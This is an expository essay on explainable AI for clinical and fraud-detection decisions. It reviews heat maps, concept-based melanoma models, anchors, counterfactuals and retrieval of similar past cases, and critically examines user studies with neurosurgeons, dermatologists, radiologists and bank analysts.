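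A dermatologist who sees a highlighted region will look for a recognised sign in it and, if there is one, will assume that the model used it. But the same region may also contain a ruler or a skin marking, which image models are known to pick up. If the region contains nothing relevant, the dermatologist cannot tell what the model reacted to. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this problem the interpretability gap in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*.

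Developers make the same assumption. *XAI-BT-EdgeNet*, a paper on detecting brain tumours, shows a heat map with red over a tumour and describes it as "confirming that the model's prediction is based on the actual tumor site". The map is evidence that the prediction was based on that location, but the network could still have reacted to something harmless there, or to the tumour's brightness on one particular scanner.

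A heat map is more useful as a warning than as confirmation. If it highlights a ruler beside the mole, the doctor has a good reason to discount the prediction. If it highlights the mole, the doctor has learned little, because almost any competent model would base its prediction on the mole.

### Testing the heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the trained model at all. They replaced the network's learned settings with random numbers, starting with the upper layers, nearest the output, and drew the heat maps again. This erases what the network has learned, so the heat maps should change. Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps, failed, as did a version of Grad-CAM that uses it to sharpen the picture. Maps from both of these methods hardly changed when the upper layers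 were randomized, and they mostly traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any training.

This test is a weak requirement. Grad-CAM would pass it in the example above, because random weights would change the map, but Grad-CAM still cannot distinguish model A from model B.

A stricter test is erasure applied to images. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as important and measured how much the model's output changed. This tests whether the region affected the output, but again not what in the region affected it.

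Medical scans pose an added difficulty because doctors read several kinds of image of the same organ and expect different information from each. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) compared 16 heat-map methods on such scans. Most showed roughly which kind of image mattered, but failed to pick out the important features within each kind consistently and precisely.

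### Neurosurgeons and brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested a heat map on its intended users. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in residency, to decide from MRI scans whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. Each had 25 scans to read, but six neurosurgeons dropped out early. For each scan, they gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the model's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing the heat map.

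The heat maps came from SmoothGrad rather than Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad calculates how sensitive the model's output is to each point of the image, repeats this on several copies with random noise added, and averages the results. Jin and colleagues chose it from 16 methods because it scored best on their measure of faithfulness, so a poor choice of method probably doesn't explain the result.

The model was right on 88% of the scans. Jin and colleagues also report how often the neurosurgeons agreed with the model, which lets readers separate the decisions where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

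| | Unaided | With the prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Correct decisions when the model was right (of 670) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Correct decisions when the model was wrong (of 89) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

Seeing the model's prediction raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy significantly. The heat map added another 0.8 points, well within what chance could produce. After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons changed 44 of their 759 answers, always to agree with the model, and 36 of the changes were correct. After seeing the heat map, they changed only 13 answers, nine of them correctly.

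The bottom row, which covers the decisions where the model was wrong, matters most for reasoning. Unaided, the neurosurgeons were right in 56% of these decisions. Seeing the model's prediction lowered this to 47%, and adding the heat map led to only one more correct decision. The heat map did not help them notice the model's mistakes, though the row covers only three scans that the model misread.

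The design may understate the effect of heat maps, because each neurosurgeon had already answered twice before seeing one, and people are often reluctant to change an answer they have just given. Showing the heat map together with the prediction might have had more effect, for better or worse. However, when Jin and colleagues asked before each heat map whether the reader wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 neurosurgeons said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want a heat map when they disagreed with the model.

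Jin and colleagues blame the content of the heat maps, which gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. A neurosurgeon who disagrees with the model usually already knows where the tumour is. They need to know which features of the tumour suggest a lower grade, which a coloured patch cannot show.

### Deliberately biased models

The hope that explanations will expose a model's mistakes has influenced regulation. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map to an X-ray model does not exempt it. But the exemption reflects the same hope, that a clinician who sees the basis for a recommendation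 should be able to reject a bad one.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this premise in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

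The analysis covers the 457 clinicians who were randomised and completed at least one case. The model's predictions were shown alone to 231 of them and with heat maps to the other 226. Everyone judged two patients unaided, three with a sound model and three with a model that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline.

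| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat map recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it may have recovered nothing. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would still have done about 4 points worse than with no model.

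This is stronger evidence than the neurosurgeon study because it has far more participants, assigns the heat maps at random and includes many more wrong predictions. However, it used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine patients or order further tests. For safety, somebody has to find the bias before the model is used on the ward. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* cites the study to argue for testing a model on the population it will serve, checking its performance on subgroups of patients and monitoring it once it is in use.

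*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities, such as fractures, in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Seeing its Grad-CAM heat maps and diagnoses generally made participants more accurate, but not on the examinations the model got wrong. Participants saw each heat map before the diagnosis it was meant to explain, so the study cannot show what a heat map adds to a prediction.

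Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The experimenters had drawn those explanations by hand, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't explain the failure. The review also cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians gave no more attention to the explanation when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

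### Models that name the signs

Concept-based models are designed to name the signs behind a diagnosis, which a heat map does not do. In the basic design, called a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts which of a list of signs that doctors understand are present in the image. A second stage then predicts the diagnosis from those signs alone.

The model in the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, bases its diagnoses on named signs. Dermatologists agreed on a list of signs for melanoma and for nevi, which are ordinary moles. The melanoma signs include grey patterns, thick branching lines and black dots towards the edge. Fourteen dermatologists, who already knew the biopsy results, then marked which signs they saw in 3,611 images and outlined them. The network learned to predict these signs, and a fixed rule diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma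 signs, and nevus otherwise.

Training also rewarded the network for having its heat maps in the right places. Chanda and colleagues minimised

L = L_C + 10 L_A

where L_C measures errors in the predicted signs and L_A measures how poorly the Grad-CAM map for each sign overlaps with the region the dermatologists outlined. The doctor sees the name of the sign, an outline of its location and a note on whether the evidence for it is strong. Outlines replaced the usual colours because the dermatologists who advised on the design complained that the colours hid the mole.

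A list of named signs lets the doctor check and dispute each sign separately, which a heat map does not. Suppose the screen lists grey patterns and black dots at the edge, and the doctor sees that the "dots" are hairs. With only one sign left, the model's own rule would change the diagnosis to nevus. The doctor can also reject the diagnosis for reasons that aren't on the list.

But the first stage is still an ordinary neural network. It might predict grey patterns because of an ink mark that often appeared with them in the training images. The outline makes this easier to notice but cannot rule it out, for the same reason a heat map cannot.

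Clinicians also often disagree about which signs a mole shows. Chanda and colleagues compared the signs that different clinicians had picked for the same mole, using a score that is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average was 0.28 between pairs of clinicians and 0.27 between the model and the clinicians. The model therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but neither figure is high. The list of signs also included "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the model's most common explanation for them, though it gives a dermatologist little beyond the diagnosis itself.

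### The cost in accuracy

In the 2024 study, forcing the model to use named signs did not seem to make it less accurate, even though it could not use patterns that have no name. The sign-based model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for the same network trained to predict the diagnosis directly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a model classifies correctly. Chanda and colleagues say they refute the idea of a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but that claim is too strong because each figure has a margin of error of more than five points either way.

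Labelling is the larger difficulty, because a hospital may have thousands of images with a biopsy result but very few on which a dermatologist has outlined every sign. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues report in their next study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), that the first model did not generalise well enough because it could learn only from annotated images.

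They gave the network two separate outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the signs, so that they could train the diagnosis output on images without annotations. The new model reached 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic not included in training, both reached about 77%.

After the change, the signs no longer determine the diagnosis, a drawback that the accuracy figures do not show. In the second model, both come from the same network but neither determines the other, so the model can diagnose melanoma while listing signs that had little influence on that diagnosis. A doctor who rejects a sign therefore no longer knows whether the diagnosis should change. The explanation may be just as plausible as before, but there is less reason to think it is faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis.

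### Dermatologists with named signs

The 2024 study tested its explanations on 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. They diagnosed the same images three times, at least two weeks apart, first unaided, then with the prediction alone, and finally with the prediction and its explanation. Each set of images had 14 different moles, half of them melanomas, with one shown twice.

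Clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the prediction alone and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The gain from the prediction was highly significant, but the further gain from the explanation was not. When the explanation was added, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Those with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of moles under magnification, tended to gain slightly more from the explanations, which makes sense because clinicians have to recognise the listed signs to use them.

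The explanations had a clearer effect on attitudes. Clinicians' confidence was 12% higher and their trust in the model 18% higher than with the prediction alone. Their agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases overall, and from 63.0% to 67.9% where the model was wrong. The 63.0% to 67.9% increase could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that named signs help doctors catch errors. When both the clinician and the model diagnosed melanoma, trust was higher if the model's signs matched those the clinician had picked in the first round. Similarly, some cardiologists approved of SHAP charts that matched their first guess.

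In the 2025 study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study succeeded where the earlier one did not. The model was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, and the screen showed only the model's highest-confidence explanation. The last change seems the most interesting, because the earlier study had also shown signs for which the model had weak evidence.

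However, the 2.8-point improvement is small. Each of the 16 images counts for 6.25 points, so the gain is less than half an additional correct answer per dermatologist. A simple count also gives weaker evidence than the p-value, since a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time if the explanations made no difference. The result was significant among the 51 dermatologists with webcams but not among the 25 with the dedicated device, whose average gain was similar, at 2.3 points.

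The order of the two conditions is a more serious problem. Every dermatologist saw the prediction alone first and the explanation about three weeks later, with the same images in the same sequence. Any benefit from seeing the images again therefore counts as a benefit of the explanation. Chanda and colleagues did not tell the dermatologists that the images were the same, and they cite research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But that research concerns radiology, and a striking mole may be easier to remember than a chest X-ray.

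The 2024 study offers a partial check because it used the same fixed order. Adding the explanation after the prediction brought a gain of only 0.9 points, including any effect of repetition. If another look at the images reliably added 2.8 points, the gain should have been at least that large, unless the explanations did enough harm to offset it. But this was the clinicians' third look rather than their second, and practice may help most the first time. Their second look came with the prediction, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

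Order could therefore explain some or all of the 2025 gain, though there is no evidence that it did. Having half the dermatologists start with the explanations would have largely settled the question at no extra cost.

If the explanations helped, it may have been because the dermatologists agreed with the model more often. In the eye-tracking data, which cover 753 decisions in each phase, they disagreed with the model 109 times when they saw only its prediction and 95 times when they also saw an explanation. Following a fairly accurate model more often will usually raise accuracy, whether or not anybody reasons better about the mole. The dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when it showed an explanation, but there was also more to look at.

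### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies to determine which kinds of explanation work in medical imaging. Of these, 37 tested attribution methods, mostly heat maps, and only six tested concept-based explanations. They conclude that heat maps tend to improve clinicians' opinions of a system but have little clear effect on their decisions, and that concept-based explanations and explanations by example look more promising.

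The better studies of heat maps support this. Besides the neurosurgeon experiment, the review includes a trial in which 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading real chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

The evidence for concept-based explanations is weaker. In the review's largest study of them, 46 clinicians in six hospitals rated explanations of fetal ultrasound scans as useful in roughly three-quarters of cases. High ratings may not mean better accuracy, since the dermatologists' ratings rose in the 2024 study without any clear gain in accuracy. The most direct comparison comes from prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly and did not find more lesions with them, whereas seven radiologists in a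 separate study scored scans more accurately with concept-based explanations. The two studies used different AI systems, so the type of explanation is only one possible reason for the difference. The review includes neither of the dermatology studies, which had more participants than any of its concept-based studies and less encouraging results.

Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions as positive, but this overall tally also needs to be read with care. They cite the neurosurgeon study's rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came before anyone saw a heat map. Elsewhere in the review, they note that the heat map added nothing significant.

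The quality of the studies is poor by the review's own assessment. It rates 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. That makes 52 ratings for 51 studies, so the review seems to have counted one study twice. Thirty-three of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the review rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a protective effect used explanations designed specifically to discourage automatic agreement.

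## Rules, counterfactuals and similar past cases

Experts seldom defend a judgement by scoring each factor. A doctor is more likely to cite a rule about which findings together indicate a serious problem, name the result that would have changed the diagnosis, or recall a similar patient. Developers have built explanations of individual predictions in all three forms. Rules and counterfactuals only explain the model's output, whereas a similar past case with a confirmed diagnosis also gives the doctor some evidence about the patient.

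### Rules that are enough for the prediction

LIME's inventors were also among its critics. A LIME chart for the review "This movie is not bad" may show that "not" counted towards a positive verdict, but it gives no sign of where else that holds, and a reader could easily apply it to "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the scores with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that nearly guarantee the model's output, whatever the values of the other features. Two numbers describe it:

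precision(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A ]

coverage(A) = P[ z meets A ]

Here f is the model, x is the case and z is a randomly altered copy of x. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% and prefer the rule with the widest coverage among those that qualify.

For the invented sepsis patient, the rule "low blood pressure and raised lactate" has a precision of 100%, because the two findings keep the score at 0.70 or more with or without fever. If all eight combinations of findings are equally likely, the rule covers a quarter of possible patients. "Low blood pressure" alone covers half of them, but its precision is 50%, because the alarm also requires raised lactate.

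The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidate rules at each step. It can't test every altered copy on a realistic model, so it estimates each candidate's precision from samples and takes most of them for the candidates it can't yet rank.

Precision depends on where the copies come from. Suppose the program draws them from a ward where 19 patients in 20 have raised lactate. "Low blood pressure" alone then reaches 95% precision, and the search will select it because it covers more patients. Lactate disappears from the explanation, much as it did from the Shapley chart when the reference case also had raised lactate.

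Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken a machine learning course. The students saw explanations of some predictions and then guessed the model's output on new cases or answered "I don't know". On data about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor guessed 43% of the time and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation guessed 89% of the time and were right in 68% of their guesses. After two explanations, however, guesses on the income data were slightly more accurate with LIME than with anchors (90% against 87%), while guesses on data about reoffending were much less accurate with LIME (73% against 96%).

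It is useful to know when an explanation stops applying, but the students were only predicting the model's output. A doctor who can predict exactly when a sepsis alarm will sound still doesn't know whether the patient has sepsis.

Anchors also work badly near the decision boundary. When a model gave a 57% probability that a man earned over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded features, so it was hardly a general rule.

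### The smallest change that reverses the output

A counterfactual is a changed version of the case for which the model would give a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the standard example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000, who would have received it on £45,000. To find such a case, a program looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

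λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real case x. The program solves this repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. It resembles training a model, except that the model's settings stay fixed and the input moves.

As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

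where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much feature k typically varies. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot anyway. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, favours changing a few features substantially over changing all of them slightly, so the result is short enough to read.

The choice of distance measure can change the counterfactual a good deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual grade average of −1.6, while scaled distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4. The counterfactuals for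 the two black students in the example also changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the model.

The sepsis patient has two counterfactuals, since either normal lactate (a score of 0.35) or normal blood pressure (0.40) would clear the alarm. When the program records findings only as present or absent, each counterfactual changes one finding, so both are equally close to the patient's actual case. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals in such cases. A doctor who saw only one might conclude that the other finding didn't matter and double-check only one of the two measurements.

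Neither counterfactual predicts what treatment would do. A drug that tightens the blood vessels might return blood pressure to normal and stop the alarm while the infection kept spreading. An antibiotic might save the patient without changing any of the three findings in the first hour. The formula relates measurements to a score and includes no information about causes. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causes and treat the features as independent. They suggest that medical professionals choosing an intervention might eventually benefit from counterfactuals generated by an accurate causal model, which is much harder to build.

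### Plausible and achievable changes

The closest counterfactual can also be useless as advice. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the examples of a severely disabled life insurance applicant who is told to do more sport and a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary. They want a counterfactual to be plausible, meaning it resembles cases that actually occur, and actionable, meaning a realistic series of steps leads to it. Plausibility also matters because models tend to be less reliable where they had little training data.

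Their method, FACE, always ends at a real case from the data:

1. It links every pair of cases that lie close together.
2. It gives each link a length of −log(p) × distance, where p is the estimated density of cases halfway along the link. Routes through sparsely populated regions therefore become long.
3. It deletes links that stand for impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
4. Among the cases that get the desired output with enough confidence, and that lie in a well-populated region, it picks the one with the shortest route.

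Doctors have less need than loan applicants for counterfactuals that a person can act on. "If you were ten years younger" doesn't help an applicant, but a doctor may learn a lot from seeing that the alarm would not go off for a younger patient with the same results. They might decide that the model puts too much weight on age. Implausible counterfactuals are a problem for both, since nobody can reason about, for example, a patient whose lower blood pressure figure exceeds the upper one.

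### Clinicians' opinions of rules and counterfactuals

There is little evidence on how professionals use either kind of explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had rated at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within a day. For each patient, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an anchor, in random order. One counterfactual lowered the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply and raised their blood pressure, which brought them below the high-risk threshold.

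All three types of explanation increased the clinicians' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and changed which measurements they ranked as most important. Attributions had the largest effects. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several types together.

However, the comparison favored the attributions because their longer lists gave people more to add to a ranking. Each attribution chart listed its five highest-scoring measurements plus any that appeared in the other two explanations, while the counterfactuals and anchors listed 3.8 measurements on average. A more basic limitation is that it is impossible to tell whether the extra trust was deserved, because the clinicians had no diagnosis to get right or wrong and every patient was high-risk by design.

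*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured behaviour instead of ratings. Participants relied on the AI significantly more when counterfactuals gave a range of values that would change the output, but not when they gave a single value. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features of the case, because then even participants who got no explanation mostly followed the AI.

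Developers can now alter a medical scan to show what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a way to do this with much smaller changes than earlier methods, but leaves to future work whether clinicians find the images useful.

Phrasing an explanation as an argument may not be enough to get experts to use it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical users assessed computer-generated arguments about why a patient had briefly lost consciousness. They rated the arguments reasonably plausible, comprehensible and complete, but were reluctant to use them to explain a decision to a colleague. To address this, the researchers propose making the arguments more specific to the patient.

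### Finding similar cases

Example-based explanations show the expert past cases that resemble the new one. The program needs a store of cases with known outcomes and a measure of distance, and it retrieves the k nearest cases. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, use

d(a, b) = √ Σ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j. The values a and b can be the inputs themselves, such as the amount and time of a payment, or they can be the SHAP scores that explain each prediction. Weerts and colleagues give a reason for using the scores. If a model treats payments above $10,000 differently, two payments just either side of that line look almost identical on the inputs, although the model handled them in different ways.

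In the sepsis alarm example, each of these past patients differs from the new patient in a single finding, so they are all equally similar to the new patient on the inputs. The last column uses Shapley values calculated relative to a patient with no findings.

| Past patient | Alarm | Findings that differ | Distance between explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever, low blood pressure, raised lactate | Yes | 1 | 0.10 |
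| Fever, normal blood pressure, raised lactate | No | 1 | 0.30 |
| Fever, low blood pressure, normal lactate | No | 1 | 0.35 |

Searching past cases by the distance between explanations finds the patient whose alarm sounded for nearly the same reasons. This is the right comparison for a doctor who wants to know how often this kind of alarm has been correct. But it leaves out anything the model doesn't use. If the new patient fell down the stairs this morning, the most instructive past case may be another patient who fell. Only a search on the inputs could find that patient, and only if somebody had recorded the fall.

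Retrieved cases help only if their recorded outcomes are correct. *Mind the gap*, an article on image retrieval in radiology, argues that each stored case needs a reliable diagnosis, ideally from a tissue sample or another accepted test, and that otherwise even the most similar case can mislead. Banks have the same problem with money laundering, because for many transactions nobody ever establishes whether laundering took place.

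### Fraud analysts at a Dutch bank

Weerts and colleagues built their system for fraud analysts at Rabobank. It shows the new alert and similar past cases as dots on a chart, spaced by similarity and coloured by whether each past case was fraud. If most of the similar cases were false alarms, the analyst has grounds to doubt the new alert. In an earlier study, they had found that SHAP explanations alone did not seem to improve decisions about alerts. The chart is meant to help analysts judge whether the prediction is reasonable rather than to explain how the model reached it.

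Weerts and colleagues used simulated analysts for their main test. A formula estimated each alert's chance of fraud from the share of its neighbours that were fraudulent, giving nearer ones more weight. They compared the formula's ranking of alerts with a ranking by the model's confidence. On three of four datasets, including the bank's, the formula mostly ranked the alerts better. Measuring similarity on SHAP scores worked best on all but one dataset. On the fraud data, the formula needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model, so showing an analyst only the most similar case may not be enough.

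This suggests that the neighbours contain useful information, but an analyst may weigh 20 dots differently from a formula. Four of the bank's analysts tried the system and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, but nobody measured their decisions. Their comments suggested that the chart illustrated hunches they already had about which fraud rules to trust.

### Strep throat by telephone camera

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) directly compared examples with feature contributions. The 121 participants, all physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants who see patients remotely, judged from a photograph and a list of symptoms whether each patient had strep throat. For the first four patients they had the Centor score, a standard checklist. For the next four they had an AI's verdict with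 one of three additions: figures on the AI's general accuracy, a bar chart of four visible signs such as pus and redness, or four photographs of other throats, two with the same diagnosis and two with the opposite one.

| Support | Strep cases identified (%) | Negative cases identified (%) | Agreement with the advice (%) | Negative cases sent for a test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10 | 75 | 42 | 30 |
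| AI with accuracy figures | 62 | 77 | 69 | 45 |
| AI with feature contributions | 60 | 65 | 63 | 51 |
| AI with examples | 62 | 90 | 76 | 40 |

Clinicians who saw examples did significantly better on negative cases than those who saw feature contributions, by 25 percentage points. Each clinician had only two such cases with the AI, so the gap amounts to an average of half a case per clinician.

The comparison with the Centor score is less informative than it looks, because the score always came first and was used with different patients. The score also gave even the true strep cases a likelihood of only 11 to 17%, which most people would read as a "no", whereas the AI gave a plain positive or negative.

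The AI was also always right, although the participants did not know this. The agreement column therefore measures accuracy too, and the experiment can't show whether examples helped the clinicians recognise a healthy throat or were just more persuasive, which would do harm whenever the AI was wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw the prediction alone. The group shown accuracy figures comes closest, and its agreement with the AI was not significantly lower than that of the group shown examples.

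Finally, Gomez and colleagues invented the AI's output and chose the examples of similar throats by hand, so a real system might find worse matches.

### Examples when the model is wrong

In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw similar plates caught more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw ingredient lists. Other studies with lay people are less encouraging. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes earlier work by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a program's readings of handwritten digits. Those who saw three similar digits from the training data still recognised the program's errors, but considered them less wrong than people without explanations did.

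Ford and Keane then showed 96 online workers such examples for familiar Arabic numerals and for numerals in Kannada, an Indian script that participants were unlikely to know. With Kannada, participants took longer and found it harder to tell the program's correct readings from its mistakes. A person has to know which differences matter before a comparison helps. This favours giving examples to specialists, although a specialist facing a rare disease may be in much the same position as the participants reading Kannada.

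*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that non-experts caught more misclassifications when they saw examples typical of the predicted class than when they saw just the closest cases. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7, but did not rate the examples as more helpful.

Adding a similar case with the opposite outcome seems a natural safeguard, since it invites people to compare. In *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 89 participants rated explanations of a system's predictions about whether a drinker was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They found the most similar past drinker a good explanation, but gave lower ratings when the system also showed the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. Gates and colleagues treat this as a reason not to show the second case. But about half of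 the system's predictions were wrong, so the second case may have helped by making people less convinced.

### Radiologists with retrieved scans

The best evidence that past cases help professionals comes from tools that make no prediction. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, built a program that takes an MRI scan of a growth in or around the eye and finds similar scans with confirmed diagnoses. Thirty-six radiologists, most with little or no experience of such scans, each diagnosed four patients with the tool and four without, and half used the tool first. They could use Google and the usual reference sites throughout.

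Radiologists were right in 63.2% of readings without the tool and 73.6% with it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049), and took about the same time. Accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 patients, fell for nine and did not change for the rest. For three patients it fell from two-thirds to zero. Only three radiologists contributed to each patient's figure, but these three cases in which all of them were wrong suggest that a past case that looks convincingly similar can mislead every reader.

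Rumberger and colleagues also report a larger gain, from 55.9% in readings where radiologists used only ordinary references to 70.6% where they used only the tool. This comparison overstates the tool's benefit. Radiologists tended to skip references when they recognised a disease at once, and they did so in 30% of readings without the tool but only 8% of readings with it. The first figure therefore leaves out many easy readings of the kind that the second includes. The difference of about 10 points is more reliable.

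Studies of lung scans suggest the same. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainees' accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6% with retrieved cases, but there were so few readings that this could easily be chance (p = 0.302). An earlier study of the same software found a significant rise among residents, from 18.4% to 33.6%. However, its participants had no reference material in the unaided round, so some of the gain may have come from having any reference material at all, rather than from the retrieved cases specifically.

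These experiments do not show that explaining a prediction with examples would work equally well. The radiologists were not given a prediction, so they had to compare the scans and reach a diagnosis themselves.

### Arguing from precedent

A similar past case can only suggest an outcome, because the new patient always differs from the old one somehow. Lawyers have a stricter way to argue from past cases. If a court awarded damages for a minor injury caused by slight carelessness, it should award them for a serious injury caused by gross carelessness. Researchers in AI and law turned this argument into a method for justifying a model's predictions, and Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) extend that method in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*. The method requires a list of relevant factors and the outcome each one favours. A new case must have the same outcome as a past case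 if it is at least as strong for that outcome on every factor.

Consider two invented past patients, with fever, low pressure and high lactate all counting towards sepsis.

| | Temperature (°C) | Upper blood pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past patient 1 | 38.2 | 88 | 2.9 | Yes |
| New patient | 38.5 | 82 | 3.8 | ? |
| Past patient 2 | 38.9 | 76 | 4.6 | No |

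The new patient has a higher temperature, lower blood pressure and higher lactate than patient 1, so under the precedent the diagnosis must be sepsis. This follows strictly if one accepts that any patient whose factors all point to sepsis at least as strongly as patient 1's must have the same outcome. Of these explanations, this kind comes closest to real deduction about the case. A perfectly precise anchor also supports a deduction, but only about whether the alarm will sound.

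In medicine that premise is often false. Patient 2, for example, had stronger signs of sepsis than the new patient on every factor, but turned out to have a virus and heavy internal bleeding. By the same reasoning, we would have to conclude from patient 2 that the new patient does not have sepsis. Peters and colleagues call a set of past cases inconsistent when two of them lead to opposite conclusions in this way.

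A conflict between past cases in law suggests that some court made a mistake or overlooked a distinction, because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. In medicine, two patient records can conflict even when both are accurate. The three factors then cannot settle the diagnosis, so the doctor has reason to look for something outside the list, such as a falling blood count.

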